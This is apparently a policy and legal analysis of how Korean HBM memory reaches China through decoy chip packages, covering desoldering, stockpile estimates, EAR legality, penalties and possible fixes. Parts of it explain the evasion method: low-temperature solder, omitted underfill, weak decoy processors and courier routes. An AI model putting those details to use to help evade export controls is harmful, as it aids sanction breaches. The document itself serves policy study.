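Removing and reusing an HBM stack is likely to be technically difficult. The stack sits on thousands of tiny solder joints, and in an ordinary AI chip the packaging firm fills the space between them with a resin that hardens, so melting the solder does not free the stack. The memory chips inside the stack are also joined with solder, so the heat that loosens the stack may damage it internally. Anyone who removes it in one piece then has to clean the contacts well enough for another packaging firm to attach it to a new processor.

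But these difficulties are much smaller if the packaging firm wants the memory to come off. It can leave out the resin and use a solder that melts at a lower temperature. Common lead-free solder melts at about 217 degrees Celsius, while a tin-bismuth alloy melts at about 138. If the firm used the alloy under the stack, a technician could melt the joints there without melting those inside the stack. Patel and colleagues suspected something like this, describing "very weak low-temperature solder bumps" and memory packaged only "in the loosest way possible".

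Wang could therefore be right about a normal package and wrong about the kind SemiAnalysis had in mind. Examining one of Faraday's packages would show which solder SPIL used and whether the package contained resin, but nobody appears to have published such an examination.

The 2026 report counts against the word "impossible", since The Information's sources described workshops doing this. TechRadar reports that, according to the *Seoul Economic Daily*, the stacks are damaged when they are heated too much or too quickly. This detail makes the account more credible, because one would expect the process to fail that way. It also suggests that a careful workshop loses fewer stacks than a hurried one. Still, none of the published accounts includes a test of a recovered stack in a working AI chip.

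Price may explain part of the disagreement. Grunewald and Akula, two researchers on export controls, estimate that 7 million stacks which Samsung sold to Chinese companies in December 2024 were worth over $1 billion (*High-Bandwidth Memory: The Critical Gaps in US Export Controls*, 2026, published by AI Frontiers). That comes to roughly

$1 billion ÷ 7 million ≈ $143 per stack.

Near that price, a buyer could not afford to ruin many stacks, so a package designed to be taken apart would have been almost essential. At the 2026 price of about $4,000, smugglers can afford such losses even with ordinary packages.

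### Thirteen million stacks

Most of the foreign HBM that China had by 2025 came from Chinese companies' open purchases before the ban, not through the gap. While those companies were still stockpiling, BTW Media quoted Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, as saying that American AI companies had fully booked the capacity of manufacturers other than Samsung. Samsung had reason to sell to China because, according to SemiAnalysis, it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips.

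In September 2025 SemiAnalysis put the total at about 13 million stacks. The parts work out as follows, with the first row obtained by subtraction:

| How the memory reached China | Stacks | Did the new HBM ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Samsung, outside the December 2024 window | 4.4 million | No, if shipped before the window |
| Directly from Samsung, between 2 and 31 December 2024 | 7 million | No, exporters did not yet have to comply |
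| From other suppliers or by other routes | 1.6 million | Depends on the date and the route |
| Total | 13 million | |

Seven million stacks in four weeks is about 240,000 a day. Samsung probably could not have made them that fast, so it must have been shipping memory it had already built. It had time to prepare, since by Grunewald and Akula's count the US government had been signalling for nine months that controls were coming.

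The HBM ban did not prohibit these sales. However, Huawei had been on the Entity List long before the ban, and Patel and colleagues write that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to it. A seller who knew that Huawei was the real buyer could have broken the Entity List rules even in November 2024.

Packages like Faraday's account for at most the 1.6 million stacks in the third row, about 12 per cent of the total. The number is probably far lower, because that row also includes memory from other manufacturers. It may be zero, since in April SemiAnalysis had described all 13 million stacks as bought before any ban.

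The total rests largely on SemiAnalysis, which cites its own data, and other writers mostly repeat the figure. They also divide it differently. Grunewald and Akula add 6 million stacks that Huawei and Baidu bought earlier from Samsung to the 7 million from December, which attributes the whole total to Samsung. SemiAnalysis's breakdown leaves 1.6 million for other suppliers and routes.

One check is to compare the stockpile with Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks. If every one of these chips had needed that many, Huawei would have used

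(507,000 + 805,000) × 8 ≈ 10.5 million stacks.

This is too high, because most of the 2024 chips were the simpler 910B. SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but its own figures imply that at least 2.5 million stacks should have been left. Other Chinese chip designers may have used the difference, and some memory is lost when a finished package doesn't work, or the total may be somewhat too high. The total is a reasonable rough estimate of the stockpile's size.

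### Warnings that the scheme would return

SemiAnalysis's figures also showed why more smuggling was likely. In September 2025 it estimated that Chinese factories could make enough processors for more than 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but that CXMT could supply HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. With every eight smuggled stacks, China could turn a processor it could already make into a finished AI chip. Patel and colleagues wrote of a "very strong incentive" to get HBM into China and asked US intelligence agencies to look for smuggling like the Faraday case.

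The technique was publicly known by then. Members of SemiWiki had discussed it in April in a thread called *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, and the SemiAnalysis article described the necessary steps.

Grunewald and Akula returned to the subject on 2 February 2026, describing the breach as apparently contained. They attributed that judgement to SemiAnalysis and noted that it was based on the companies' revenues. But they wrote that it "seems likely" that others would divert HBM in similar ways or were already doing so, because Korean memory was far better and more plentiful than Chinese memory and BIS had too few resources to enforce its rules. TechRadar later summarised them as describing the breach as apparently contained, which is accurate but makes them sound more reassured than they were.

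They asked BIS to issue "red flag" warnings to chipmakers, packaging firms and other vendors about orders in which the HBM would be easy to remove after export. They also wanted BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules. The exclusion for co-packaged chips was still in place nine months later, when The Information published its report.

A warning about easily removed memory would have applied to the Faraday case as SemiAnalysis described it, but might not have applied to the later South Korean case. Stan's summary of The Information's report mentions no special solder. If the workshops were heating normally made packages, the only unusual thing the packaging firms could have noticed was how weak the processors were.

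### How the two cases compare

| | Case reported in 2025 | Case reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Samsung HBM2E | Samsung and SK hynix HBM, including HBM3E |
| Buyer of the memory | Faraday, an established design company, through Samsung's distributor | A smuggler's own chip design firm |
| Processor | Cheap 16-nanometre logic die | Server processors too weak for data centres |
| Packaging | SPIL in Taiwan | Firms in Taiwan, South Korea and South-East Asia |
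| Route into China | Shipped by Faraday | Shipped to Hong Kong, then carried across the border |
| Companies named | Yes | Only the memory makers |
| Main evidence | CoAsia's revenue | Interviews with smugglers and Huawei's customers |

The newer memory makes the 2026 scheme more valuable to China. A fast HBM3E stack has about 2.7 times the bandwidth of an HBM2E stack, so 1,000 recovered stacks provide as much bandwidth as roughly 2,700 HBM2E stacks.

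The intermediaries have changed too. Faraday is listed in Taiwan and has other customers to lose, and all the memory reportedly came through a single distributor that Samsung could question. This may be why publicity ended the trade, if it did. The smuggler in the 2026 report runs a company whose processors exist to justify its orders for memory. If someone exposes the company, he can close it and open another, but he would need to persuade a memory supplier to sell to the new firm.

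SemiAnalysis named companies, which gave them a chance to reply and let outsiders examine their accounts, but it only inferred that the memory was being removed. The Information's sources in the trade described the removal, but its article did not name the design firm or the packaging firms. Together the two reports make it quite likely that the method has been used at least once. They are not fully independent, however, because SemiAnalysis's 2025 account had been public for a year and a half when The Information's article appeared. A smuggler could have copied the method from that account, or a source could have used it to invent a smuggling story.

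## Whether the reported exports were legal

Tom's Hardware called the smugglers' packages "legal exports", and the SemiAnalysis text reposted in *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* described Faraday's shipments as "technically allowed". Both judgements rest on the package's control number. But the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also prohibit some conduct based on what people know or intend, and they restrict sales connected with Huawei more tightly than most other sales. Neither BIS nor a court appears to have ruled on the use of a decoy processor, so part of the answer is inference.

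It is debatable which control number applies, but someone who arranges the whole route, knowing that a workshop will remove the memory and sell it in China, very probably breaks US law. A packaging firm probably does not break the law if it believes it is making an ordinary slow processor.

### Whether processing is the dominant function

The package is exempt from the HBM licence requirement only if its dominant function is processing. An exporter would point out that a slow processor still processes data and that BIS set no minimum speed.

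Other parts of the EAR support the exporter's case. When BIS bases a test on value, it gives a percentage. Under the *de minimis* rule, for example, goods made abroad generally stay outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of their value, but the HBM note gives no percentage. BIS can also directly limit the memory in a finished chip. In January 2026, it offered case-by-case review of applications to export some AI chips to China if their total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). That limit affects how officials review an application, not whether the exporter needs a licence, but BIS could have put a similar limit in the HBM note.

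Judging a chip by the buyer's plans also raises a practical problem. If purpose decided the function, a package that a university bought to run software would have a different control number from an identical one that a workshop bought to take apart. Exporters normally classify a product by its specifications.

TechRadar takes the other side, arguing that processing can hardly dominate when almost all the value is in the memory. But a test based on value would depend on market prices. Suppose a processor costs $1,000 and carries eight stacks. At the recent Shenzhen price of $4,000 a stack, the memory makes up

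$32,000 ÷ $33,000 ≈ 97 per cent of the value.

At the $143 a stack implied by Grunewald and Akula's estimate for December 2024, it makes up

$1,144 ÷ $2,144 ≈ 53 per cent,

about the same share as in an NVIDIA AI chip. The same package would have looked like a normal AI chip by this measure in 2024 and like a box of memory in 2026. No exporter could classify chips reliably that way.

A better argument against the exporter rests on the word "dominant". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have excluded every package that contains a processor. It instead required processing to be dominant, which implied that some packages with a working processor would still count as memory. BIS wanted to keep HBM out of Chinese AI chips, and the control would be easy to evade if adding a token processor were enough to exempt a package.

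Judging the package by its design and operation fits the text better than judging it by value, but it does not save every decoy. The weak processor in the earlier example can perform 12.5 operations for each byte its memory delivers, which is enough to make real use of the memory. A cheaper decoy might perform only 1 trillion operations per second with the same eight stacks:

1 trillion operations per second ÷ 8 trillion bytes per second = 0.125 operations per byte.

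Generating text takes one or two operations per byte, so this processor could use at most an eighth of the memory's bandwidth. An exporter would struggle to argue that the other seven-eighths serves the processor. If the designer left out the circuits that connect the processor to the memory, the processor could not use the memory at all. BIS could check this from the design files or by testing a package, without asking what the buyer intended.

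A court would not automatically accept BIS's interpretation. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie*, judges defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, and they are reluctant to defer to a reading that takes the public by surprise. A reading that BIS first announced in a penalty case would therefore be open to challenge. In a criminal case, uncertainty about the rule's meaning would help the defendant even more.

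Any exporter can ask BIS for a formal classification or an advisory opinion, so a legitimate designer can easily remove the doubt. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the smuggler asked. Lawyers seem to have given the phrase little attention. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's guide to the December 2024 rule, reverses the condition by describing co-packaged chips as excluded "unless the dominant function is processing".

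### Parts built into a larger product

When BIS explained in December 2024 why it was not controlling products that contain HBM, it referred exporters to section 770.2(b) of the EAR. That section, in BIS's *Part 770*, dates from 1996 and covers parts built into machinery, equipment or other items. An exporter of a complete machine does not need separate licences for its parts, provided that they are "normal and usual components" of the machine, or that building them in is not "a device to evade the requirement for a license".

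The second condition seems written for decoys, but the word joining it to the first is "or". Read literally, an exporter has to meet only one of them. BIS may have meant "and", which would make more sense in a provision against evasion. The difference affects two of the four possible cases:

| Is the part normal in this kind of product? | Did the exporter build it in to evade a licence? | Covered on the literal reading ("or")? | Covered if BIS meant "and"? |
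|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |

A decoy most likely belongs in the bottom row, where the smuggler would fail on either reading. Cheap server processors normally use ordinary memory modules, and he attaches HBM to his only to get it across a border. His best reply would be that HBM is normal in server processors, since Intel has sold one with 64 gigabytes of it. That would move the decoy up to the second row, where he would pass because of the word "or". But Intel's processor was a powerful and expensive product for scientific computing, so it is weak evidence of what is normal in a processor too slow for any data centre to buy.

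It is less certain that section 770.2(b) applies at all. The exporter can argue that the note to 3A090.c excludes the whole package, so he does not need a general rule about parts. The interpretation just before section 770.2(b) supports him, because it treats a bearing built into a machine as one that "loses its identity as a bearing" and has no exception for evasion. BIS could answer that the note determines only the package's control number, and that the stack inside still meets the description in 3A090.c. BIS relied on section 770.2(b) when it explained why such parts need no licence of their own. On that reading, the stack needs its own licence if the exporter cannot meet the section's conditions.

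BIS could also use the regulation's next paragraph, under which parts exported "for resale, or for stock" need whatever licence their own entry requires. Memory that someone will remove and sell is, in substance, a part exported for resale. But the paragraph seems to have been written for loose parts, so this reading would stretch it. Section 770.2(b) therefore gives BIS a respectable argument against decoys, but no exporter could have been certain that it would succeed.

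### Knowledge and evasion

Several EAR prohibitions depend on "knowledge", which the regulations define more broadly than people do in everyday speech. Morgan Lewis explains that it includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a supplier cannot protect itself by refusing to ask an obvious question.

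The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764* lists violations of the EAR. One provision forbids anyone from engaging in a transaction or taking any other action "with intent to evade the provisions" of the EAR, and it does not mention control numbers.

Whether the ban on evasion covers a decoy depends on whether using one counts as evading the rules or lawfully avoiding them. When NVIDIA designed processors just below the 2022 limits, BIS changed the limits and did not accuse NVIDIA of evasion. The smuggler could argue that he did the same, because if his package needs no licence, there is no requirement for him to evade.

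The comparison with NVIDIA is weaker than it looks because NVIDIA's customers used the processors they bought, and those processors really did perform below the limit. The smuggler's customers want the memory, which is the one part of the package they could not legally buy, and the processor is there only to hide it from the licensing system. The ban on evasion would also add little if it applied only when someone had broken another rule, because the same list already prohibits ordinary violations. BIS would probably win this argument against someone who had planned the whole route, but the law is not settled.

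How far these provisions reach the others depends on what each of them knows:

- The smuggler who runs the design firm in the 2026 report is in the worst position, because he planned the scheme. He could hardly deny either knowledge or intent.
- A packaging firm knows that it is attaching expensive memory to a very slow processor. That is odd, but customers order odd products, and a designer can call one a prototype. If the customer also asks for a package that comes apart easily, as SemiAnalysis suspected in the Faraday case, the firm has much stronger reason to be suspicious.
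- Samsung or SK hynix may know only that a small design firm has ordered a lot of memory. One of the warning signs that BIS added in December 2024 is an order whose final owner or user is unclear. The manufacturer then has to find out who that is before shipping. If it asks, and gets a plausible answer, it has probably done enough.
- A commuter paid to carry a bag from Hong Kong to Shenzhen may know that the job is shady without knowing anything about US export law. The organiser who hires the couriers is more likely to know what is in the packages and why.

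A packaging firm that accepted such an order after the scheme was reported in November 2026 would find it harder to claim ignorance than one that accepted it earlier, because anyone in the industry could by then read how the scheme worked.

It is a separate violation to make a false or misleading statement to a US official, directly or through another person, in connection with an export subject to the EAR. If the design firm falsely tells Samsung that its chips are for servers in Taiwan, and the statement ends up in a licence application or a report to BIS, the firm has probably committed this violation. It is less clear whether it has done so if the statement only reaches a salesperson in Seoul. Anyone who makes a statement to BIS about such an export must also correct it if the facts or intentions change.

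### If the memory is for Huawei

The rules on Huawei can require a licence even for items that anyone else could buy without one. In May 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2020) created a foreign direct product rule for companies marked with "footnote 1" on the Entity List, and applied it to Huawei and its listed affiliates outside the United States. At first the rule covered goods that someone knew were destined for one of these companies. In August, BIS extended it to goods that will go into anything Huawei makes, buys or orders (Federal Register, 2020).

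The current rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has two conditions. The item's maker must have used certain US technology, software or machines, as almost any chipmaker does. Someone must also know either that the item will go into a part or product that Huawei produces, purchases or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the transaction. The bureau's page of official answers, *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, gives the same two alternatives for the second condition.

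An exporter who knows that the memory will go into a Huawei chip needs a licence, however powerful the item is and whatever its control number. The requirement therefore does not depend on the argument about dominant function.

Huawei's practice of asking customers to find their own HBM does not avoid this rule. Suppose an internet company buys 8,000 stacks from a broker and delivers them to Huawei, which builds them into 1,000 Ascend chips. Huawei has not purchased or ordered the memory, but it produces the chips, and producing, purchasing or ordering is each enough. The stack is also a foreign-made item in its own right, and it goes into an Ascend chip even though the processor it was packaged with does not. This answers the argument the smuggler might make, that he exported a package and the package never goes into an Ascend chip.

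The rule also covers shipments to countries other than China. For example, a delivery of HBM from South Korea to a Taiwanese designer needs a licence if the sender knows the stacks will end up in Huawei's products. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese guide for exporters, still listed the footnote 1 rule as in force in October 2026.

It is uncertain how much the smuggler knows about where the memory goes. According to TechRadar, most of the buyers are Huawei's customers, and the smuggler has presumably learnt something about his market. But if he sells to a broker who serves many chip designers, he may not know where a particular consignment goes. Sales to other buyers could also be illegal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security applies nearly identical tests to further companies, including the AI chip designer Cambricon, under footnote 4 on the same list. He would be acting legally only if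 he had good reason to think that the memory was going to a company with neither footnote.

### What the memory becomes in Shenzhen

Once a technician removes the memory stack from the package, the exclusion for co-packaged chips no longer applies, and a working stack is a 3A090.c item again.

Section 742.6, in the eCFR text for June 2026, requires a licence to export such memory to a D:5 country or to transfer it within one. The EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in the item's end use or end user. When a workshop sells a stack to a broker, who sells it to an internet company, each sale changes the user. Removing the stack from the processor may also count as a transfer, since it changes the stack's use from part of a processor to loose memory.

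Foreign-made memory probably remains subject to the EAR after it reaches China. A workshop might object that the EAR covers such memory only if someone knows it is "destined to" China, and that a stack already in Shenzhen no longer is. But on that reading, the requirement for transfers within China would not apply to Korean HBM, which is most of the HBM that BIS wanted to control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do little about resales in Shenzhen, but because those resales are illegal, the earlier steps can also be illegal. BIS's list of violations bars anyone from buying, selling, transporting or forwarding an item knowing that a violation "is intended to occur in connection with the item". Even if the package needs no licence for Hong Kong, a designer would break this rule by shipping it there knowing that a workshop will remove the memory and sell it without the required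 licence. So would a freight company or courier who knows the plan.

The designer's best defence would be that he sold a package, that the later violation concerns a stack, and that a package made in Taiwan may be outside US law. The advanced computing rule in section 734.9 greatly weakens this defence. It covers HBM if someone knows that the HBM will go into a component bound for China, unless the component is designated EAR99, the category for goods without a control number. Almost all modern processors have a control number, so the stack can be subject to the EAR before it leaves Taiwan, even if the package around it is not.

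This is the most convincing case against the smuggler, because BIS would need to prove only that he knew what the workshop was going to do, not what the product's dominant function was or that Huawei was the customer. He plainly knew, since he designed the processors to be thrown away. No published decision seems to have applied the provision to a product exported whole so that it could be taken apart. The licence requirement for the resale is settled law, but its effect on the earlier export has to be inferred, though the inference is short.

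### The law outside the United States

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export "strategic items". The list of these items largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods, and does not appear to include HBM as such. The government also restricts the transfer of some memory know-how as "national core technology", but this restriction does not cover sales of finished stacks. Samsung and SK hynix keep HBM out of China mainly because US law applies to them.

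A false customs declaration would be an offence in any of the countries on the route. In South Korea, exporting goods after declaring them as something else carries a prison sentence of up to three years. But declaring a decoy as a processor may not be false. Customs authorities almost everywhere use the Harmonised System, an international list of product codes, and its code for processors covers them "whether or not combined with memories". A working processor with eight stacks of HBM fits that description.

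The declared value is more likely than the code to expose the smuggler. If the package contains memory worth thousands of dollars and he declares the value of a cheap processor, the declaration is false regardless of the code. If he declares the true value, a customs officer may wonder why such a slow processor costs so much.

Taiwan also has a permit system for strategic high-tech goods, based largely on international lists. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of entities that Taiwanese companies need government approval to export to. A designer or packaging firm in Taiwan that knowingly supplied Huawei could break Taiwanese law as well as American law. If the firm sold to a broker in Hong Kong, the question of what it knew would arise, as it does under the US rule.

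Hong Kong controls strategic goods on the international lists, but its government has said repeatedly that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions. Under Hong Kong's own cargo rules, someone who takes goods out of the territory without listing them on a cargo manifest can be fined HK$2 million and imprisoned for seven years. Customs officers regularly use this offence against drivers who hide electronics in vehicles bound for the mainland, and it would cover packages hidden in a car boot.

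China does not prohibit imports of HBM and has every reason to want them. But a traveller who brings in commercial goods has to declare them and pay tax. Chips generally enter free of tariffs, but the importer owes value-added tax at 13 per cent. Smuggling becomes a crime for an individual at 100,000 yuan of unpaid tax. If customs officers valued the memory at $4,000 a stack, and a dollar bought 7 yuan, the courier would reach that threshold at

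100,000 ÷ (0.13 × 4,000 × 7) ≈ 27.5, or 28 stacks.

That is only 14 packages with two stacks each, which would easily fit in a suitcase. A courier who carried fewer could still face confiscation and an administrative fine. So the clearest case of smuggling on the route may be the trip from Hong Kong to Shenzhen, which breaks a law that protects Chinese tax revenue rather than American technology. This would also explain why people carry the packages by hand even though the smuggler regards the export as legal.

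### Penalties and earlier cases

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, a person who wilfully violates the EAR faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness. The statute caps these at $300,000 for each violation, adjusted upwards for inflation, or at twice the value of the transaction if that is more. For a consignment of 200 stacks worth $1,500 each at export, the maximum would be

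2 × 200 × $1,500 = $600,000.

If the smuggler sent one such shipment every day for a year, and BIS treated each as a separate violation, the total penalty could reach $219 million.

A packaging firm might fear a denial order more. BIS can use one to bar a company from dealing in goods and technology subject to the EAR, including much of the American equipment and software that chip packaging depends on. A firm that discovers it has helped a smuggler can reduce the likely penalty by reporting itself, but only if the report arrives before the US government has learnt substantially the same thing from someone else and opened an inquiry. If the firm finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't report it, BIS treats that as an aggravating factor.

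The closest precedent for the Huawei rule is the case of Seagate, the American hard drive maker. In April 2023 BIS fined it $300 million for supplying Huawei with more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without a licence. The drives were ordinary commercial products made outside the United States, and they needed a licence because Huawei was buying them. The case shows that BIS will enforce the footnote 1 rule for uncontrolled goods. But Seagate sold to Huawei openly, so BIS did not have to prove what a chain of brokers knew.

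There is less guidance on evasion. Torres Trade Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021*, a law firm's digest, describes a settlement with VTA Telecom, the Californian subsidiary of a Vietnamese state-owned telecommunications company. VTA agreed to pay $1,869,372 for six violations, one of which the digest labels as evasion. For that violation, the digest cites the provision on acting with knowledge, not the separate ban on evasion. Because VTA settled, there was no ruling on where lawful avoidance ends. The case shows that BIS brings evasion charges, but it is of little help with a product that may have needed no licence.

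Collecting a penalty from the smuggler would be difficult. The United States has an extradition treaty with South Korea, but extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and South Korea does not seem to restrict HBM itself. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or mainland China, and its agreement with Hong Kong has been suspended since 2020. Samsung, SK hynix and the large packaging firms have more to lose than the smuggler because they all depend on American technology and customers, so BIS can put pressure on them without arresting anyone.

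## Ways to close the gap

A prosecution would come after the memory has reached China, so closing the gap means stopping the packages before they get there. As of early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have proposed any change to the note on co-packaged chips. It has already used most of the tools it would need, though mainly on powerful processors.

### A memory limit for packaged chips

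BIS could require a licence for China whenever a package exceeds a certain memory bandwidth, however slow its processor. It could then refuse the shipment to Hong Kong without arguing about the package's dominant function. Putting such packages in 3A090 would also bring them under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which may not cover them now.

BIS has twice used memory bandwidth to restrict packaged chips. The first time, in April 2025, it restricted the H20, a processor NVIDIA designed for China. The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside 3A090.b. But its HBM delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, which makes the chip good at generating text. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued for restricting it because Chinese companies were probably already building supercomputers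 with it, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story on Fidelity's website.

According to NVIDIA's statement to investors, the government told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers the thresholds were 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input and output, or 1,700 for the two together.

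A decoy with eight stacks of HBM3E has a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, far above the memory figure. The requirement still does not apply to it, because BIS imposed the requirement by notifying particular companies instead of changing a control number. A notice binds only the company that receives it, and BIS cannot notify a design firm it does not know about.

In January 2026 BIS included a bandwidth limit in a public rule that relaxed its policy. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. AMD's MI325X is just under the limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and 6,000 gigabytes per second, and NVIDIA's H200 is well under them, with a TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 gigabytes per second. An eight-stack decoy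 would fail the bandwidth test, but officials wouldn't apply the test to a package outside 3A090 because its exporter doesn't submit an application.

Neither number would work well as a general limit. One fast HBM3E stack delivers 1,229 gigabytes per second, so a smuggler could stay below even the 1,400 in Intel's figures by attaching a single stack to each processor. This would take more processors, but they are cheap. If BIS lowered the limit to 1,000, it would cover that package but also some gaming hardware, such as the RTX 5090 D V2, a graphics card that NVIDIA made for China in 2025, which gets 1,344 gigabytes per second from ordinary graphics memory.

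BIS would therefore do better to count only HBM. The simplest way would be to apply the existing density test to each stack inside a package, using the stack's area rather than the package's. Every package with modern HBM would then need a licence for China, and BIS could exempt products it had reviewed. This change would also settle the doubt about oversized packages.

Under such a limit, a smuggler could still hide the packages or lie about their contents, but could no longer ship them under an accurate description. The burden would fall on companies that sell routers, programmable chips and scientific processors with HBM to China. Samsung and SK hynix would lose little lawful business if BIS exempted those products. Limits on genuine AI chips, which contain their memory, are a greater risk to them. Fortune reported that SK hynix's shares fell 3.9 per cent after the news about the H20.

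BIS could also start by notifying the 24 approved packaging firms that HBM packages bound for China need a licence. That would be quicker than writing a new rule. However, a smuggler whose processor uses an older manufacturing process can go to a firm that is not on the approved list.

### A definition of "dominant function"

BIS could instead keep the exclusion and publish guidance explaining what it means. It closed another gap this way on 31 May 2026, when it said in guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever those companies operate (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). But that guidance restated a requirement from 2023, whereas guidance on "dominant function" would define the term for the first time. An amendment to the note would be harder to challenge in court than such guidance.

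One possible definition compares computing power with memory, for example by dividing TPP by memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second. A low ratio would suggest that the package is mostly memory. The table applies this ratio to AI chips, two lawful products with modest processors, and the weak processor from the earlier example. It uses the manufacturers' figures and assumes 1,000 gigabytes per second for each stack on the weak processor.

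| Product | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP ÷ bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 8,000 | 7.5 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 3.3 |
| Weak processor with one stack | 800 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 0.59 |
| AMD Alveo U280, a card with a programmable chip | 196 | 460 | 0.43 |
| Fujitsu A64FX, a supercomputer processor | 216 | 1,024 | 0.21 |
| Weak processor with eight stacks | 800 | 8,000 | 0.10 |

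A threshold of 0.15 would catch the eight-stack decoy and none of the real products in the table, but the smuggler could respond by using fewer stacks. With one stack on each processor, his package would score higher than the H20, which Chinese companies bought to run AI models, and nearly four times as high as the A64FX, which Fujitsu designed for what was once the world's fastest supercomputer.

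Raising the threshold helps only at a high level. A processor needs no licence while its TPP is below 1,600, so a package with one stack can score up to

1,600 ÷ 1,000 = 1.6.

The threshold would have to be at least 1.6 to catch all single-stack decoys of this kind. At that level, BIS would also treat the programmable chip and the supercomputer processor as memory. The smuggler could still evade the threshold with a somewhat faster processor, either by using more than 500 square millimetres of modern logic to keep the processor's performance density down or by marketing it for something other than data centres.

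Network chips are an even worse fit. Broadcom's Jericho2, a chip for large routers, uses HBM to hold data packets while they wait for a free line. Customers buy it to move data, but it does hardly any multiplication, so its score is close to zero.

A better definition would require the logic chip to be able to use most of the memory's bandwidth in normal operation. The router chip, the programmable chip and the supercomputer processor should all pass. The cheap decoy that can use only an eighth of the memory's bandwidth would fail, as would one with no working connection between processor and memory. An exporter could use an ordinary performance test to show that a product passes. BIS already requires tests for the AI chips it reviews under the January 2026 rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample that it chooses from each batch.

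This definition would still let through a weak processor with a working memory connection, such as the one with a TPP of 800. Designing that connection takes money and expertise, which would deter some smugglers but, at $4,000 a stack, probably not the larger ones. A definition of dominant function would therefore help if added to a memory limit, but would not adequately replace one.

### Counting stacks as far as the final customer

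Under Licence Exception HBM, the count of stacks ends when the finished chips go to their designer. BIS could extend the count by requiring the designer to report how many packages it sold, how many stacks were in each, and who bought them. This would apply to the last part of the route, after the packages leave for Hong Kong.

JEDEC's HBM standard already provides for each stack to carry a serial number and date of manufacture, which a connected chip can read electronically. If BIS required memory makers to keep a record of each serial number and its buyer, an investigator who obtained a Huawei chip could learn from Samsung or SK hynix which customer had bought its memory. This might matter more than the count itself, because a designer would know that investigators could trace the stacks back to him. The dates would also show whether the stacks in new Ascend chips were made before or after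 the ban.

The count does not track packages after the designer sells them. If the designer reports selling 5,000 packages with two stacks each to a server company in Hong Kong, all 10,000 stacks are accounted for, whether the packages are in servers or in a workshop in Shenzhen. Someone would have to inspect the servers to find out, and American officials cannot do that in Hong Kong without local cooperation.

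The 1 per cent difference that the licence exception permits is also too large to allow across the whole market. One per cent of 10 million stacks is 100,000, more than the 73,000 a year that one courier could carry in the earlier example.

BIS has already written rules that continue to apply to a product after its first sale. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 control on data centres covers later transfers and changes of use, even when the person holding the chips took no part in the original export. The control also still applies to American chips after someone builds them into a foreign product. A similar provision could keep a memory stack under the rules while it is packaged with a processor.

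Most of the work would fall on companies not involved in smuggling, since NVIDIA, AMD and their suppliers handle far more HBM than any smuggler. These companies probably already keep much of this information to trace faulty parts. Smaller designers would find the work harder, and customers might object to BIS learning what they buy. No government or company appears to have proposed tracking every stack.

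### A licence before the memory reaches the packaging firm

A licence requirement for HBM shipments between third countries would let BIS stop the scheme at its first step, by refusing the design firm's order for memory before anyone made a decoy. But BIS could hardly require a licence for every such shipment, because NVIDIA's own production depends on these shipments.

The requirement could instead cover only sales to designers that BIS has not approved. A memory maker could sell without a licence to the 33 designers that BIS approved in January 2025, but would have to apply for one to supply anyone else. None of the 33 is South Korean, so Samsung might need a US licence to sell memory to Rebellions, an AI chip designer, even though both companies have their headquarters in South Korea. The South Korean government would certainly object. BIS could reduce the problem by approving established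 South Korean and Taiwanese designers before the requirement took effect.

An exemption for small orders would help start-ups but also smugglers. If orders of fewer than 1,000 stacks needed no licence, a smuggler who wanted 73,000 stacks a year could place 74 orders through several firms.

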